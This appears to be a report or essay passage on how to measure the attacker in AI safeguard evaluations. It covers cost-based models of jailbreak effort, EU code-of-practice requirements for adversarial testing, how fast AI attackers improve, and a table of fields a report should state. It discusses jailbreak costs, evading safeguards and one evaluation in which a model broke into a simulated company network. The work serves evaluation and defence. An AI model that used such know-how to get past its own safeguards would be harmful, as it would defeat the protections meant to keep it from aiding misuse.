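Testers can describe an attack by the expert hours, money or computation it takes, much as security engineers often describe a safe by how long a burglar with given tools would need to open it. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranks models on this basis. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably.

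Standardising attacker strength by cost has the advantage of connecting a test to a decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which threat actors they have in mind. Developers should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. It also advises having third parties gather or assess the evidence.

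Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could quantify attacker strength. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Their threat actor has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

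A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member needs. For $r$ fulfilled requests, this gives the time $E(r)$ spent on evading safeguards. If a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected assistant, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of causing the harm after $t$ days with the unprotected assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the chance with the protected one. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a day and needs 300, which takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to have the same chance of success. The risk per year is

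$$R=ND\int_0^\infty p(t)f(t)\,dt,$$

where $N$ is the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, and $f(t)$ describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The safeguards reduce the risk because many novices would give up before day 90.

The calculation is only safe if the red team is at least as good as the novices. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest hiring people with proven skill at evading safeguards and giving them at least the resources a novice would have, including a budget for buying jailbreaks. Red-teamers should get bonuses for success and should not own shares in the developer, because owning shares would give them a reason to fail. The developer also shouldn't train its safeguards on the red team's queries, apart from the routine patching that real attackers would face too. Otherwise, the test would measure resistance to this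 particular team.

Account bans are treated separately. Red-teamers who would have been banned carry on working, but the developer adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account. This partly answers the objection that Nasr and colleagues' attackers never risked a ban.

The main failure of cost as a unit is that it can collapse overnight. The first person to find an attack may need months, while everyone who reads about it afterwards needs minutes. If developing an attack costs $F$, each use costs $c$, and attackers use it $n$ times, the average cost per use is

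$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

If the $330 attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* had cost $100,000 to develop, using it once would cost $100,330, but using it a thousand times would cost $430 per use. A report needs to give both the development cost, $F$, and the cost of running the attack, because $F$ deters a lone novice only until somebody else publishes the attack.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this case with a jailbreak that works on everything and becomes public. The risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer who responds within one month stays below it. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, which determine the three-month figure. The case for continuing to measure after release depends less on those parameters. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a jailbreak bounty as one way to do this. A bounty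 would also show how the price of a working attack changes.

### What official texts require

A cost or a rating becomes a standard only if somebody decides how strong the attacker has to be. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), written at Scale AI, argues that red-teamers should prioritise threat models based on what real attackers might do. The most specific official text on this point is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

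Under Appendix 3 of the chapter, which covers model evaluations, developers who sign the code commit to using elicitation techniques that at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk. If a developer worries about well-funded criminals who can fine-tune a model, testing it with a few prompts from a junior employee won't meet that commitment.

This wording is about bringing out the dangerous abilities of the model under test. A separate paragraph on testing safeguards calls for state-of-the-art techniques and adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The breadth and depth of that testing depend on how much the developer relies on the safeguards. The paragraph doesn't repeat the instruction to match misuse actors. Applying the same standard to both kinds of test would be sensible, but the text doesn't clearly require it. Neither paragraph gives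 a number of attempts, a minimum success rate on known targets or any other unit of strength.

The chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible. It also says evaluators should get enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. It describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had about 15 between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, although OpenAI's own teams may have had longer.

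Another provision would help keep a reference attacker secret. When outside evaluators test a model through its developer's service, the developer could collect their attacks for training. Signatories promise not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing these attacks without express permission.

The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations." It gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines. The Act is much less specific than the code about attackers. Its preamble, as quoted by The Decoder, mentions "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of models" by internal or external testers. This wording sets no minimum attacker strength, so testing with a weak attacker could satisfy it.

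### How quickly an attacker ages

An attacker that matches real adversaries this year may fall well short of them next year. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how abruptly AI models can improve as attackers. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and had three OpenAI models try to break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, whose 12th stopped because of an unrelated technical fault, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

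Because the target was a network, these results don't show how well Astra would jailbreak another AI model. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Still, anyone who had used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference attacker would have recorded a success rate of zero for this network, and that result would have been out of date by the next generation of models. The cost of a successful attack changed just as suddenly. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, however much the institute spent on it.

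Zero Energy also can't place these models on a common scale. One failed every time and the others never failed, so the formula $\text{logit}\,P=a-d$ makes the difference in skill infinite. Tests with partial success are more useful. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds of success |
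|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 times |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

The odds rose by a far larger factor on the easy tasks than at other difficulty levels, so one number can't describe the gain in skill. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the labels don't measure difficulty very well for that model. A tester therefore has to run the new attacker on the target itself, because multiplying an old result by a general factor for newer attackers won't give a reliable update.

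In practice, developers should keep testing AI models with the old attacker to compare results with past ones, and add the strongest available attacker to judge present risk. They should repeat the second test when they release a new target model and whenever a clearly stronger attacker becomes available to the adversaries they worry about.

### What a report should state

None of the four approaches works unless outsiders can reconstruct the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the system, requests and judge used to develop an attack from those used to score it. The two sets may differ, so a report has to describe both. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the attack was built for this target or carried over from another model, or whether it was scored on new requests or on ones the attacker had practised on.

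The fields below would let another tester repeat an attack or see exactly where their own differs.

| Field | What to state | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Exact model and version, decoding settings, tools and date | Two tests use the same name for different models, as may have happened when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o victim in its persuasion games |
| Elicitation | Instructions, examples and training, and how many goals the attacker refused | Readers take refusals for a robust target; Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.5% to 71% of goals after training |
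| History with the target | Whether either model trained against the other, or on the other's outputs | A target looks robust because it has learned one attacker's habits |
| Access and knowledge | What the attacker could see and change, and what it knew of the defence | Readers mistake ignorance of the defence for its strength; knowing MELON's design raised success from 76% to 95% |
| Budget | Tries, queries, turns, computation, money and expert hours, with development listed separately, and whether later tries used earlier results | Someone compares one answer with the best of 392, or quotes $330 for an attack that took months to develop |
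| Target | Version, instructions, decoding settings, active safeguards and the model that actually answered | A product gets credit or blame for another model's answers, as when Opus 4.8 answered most of the requests in Fable 5.1's coding test |
| Goals | The full list, how the testers chose it, and which goals they used in development | Harmless requests count as failures of the target, or a practised attack looks general |
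| Judge | Version, instructions, error rates for each target, and whether the attacker saw its verdicts | Two equally safe targets score 46% and 60%, or the attacker learns to fool the judge |
| Results | Successes and tries for every goal, and the counting rule | Readers can't convert results to a common budget or see whether a few goals account for all the successes |
| Calibration | The same attacker's results on a reference target or on planted flaws | A broken or untrained attacker scores zero, and the target gets the credit |
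| Expiry | What new model, method or public jailbreak would make the developer repeat the test | An old result stays in use after attackers have improved, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |

Some of this information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. Publishing every successful attack would help real adversaries, and OpenAI is unlikely to hand out GPT-Red. A developer could instead give the complete record to an outside evaluator, who would rerun a sample of the attacks and publish whether the results matched. The developer should also keep the attacker model, because even a detailed description of a retired model is not enough to rerun the test.
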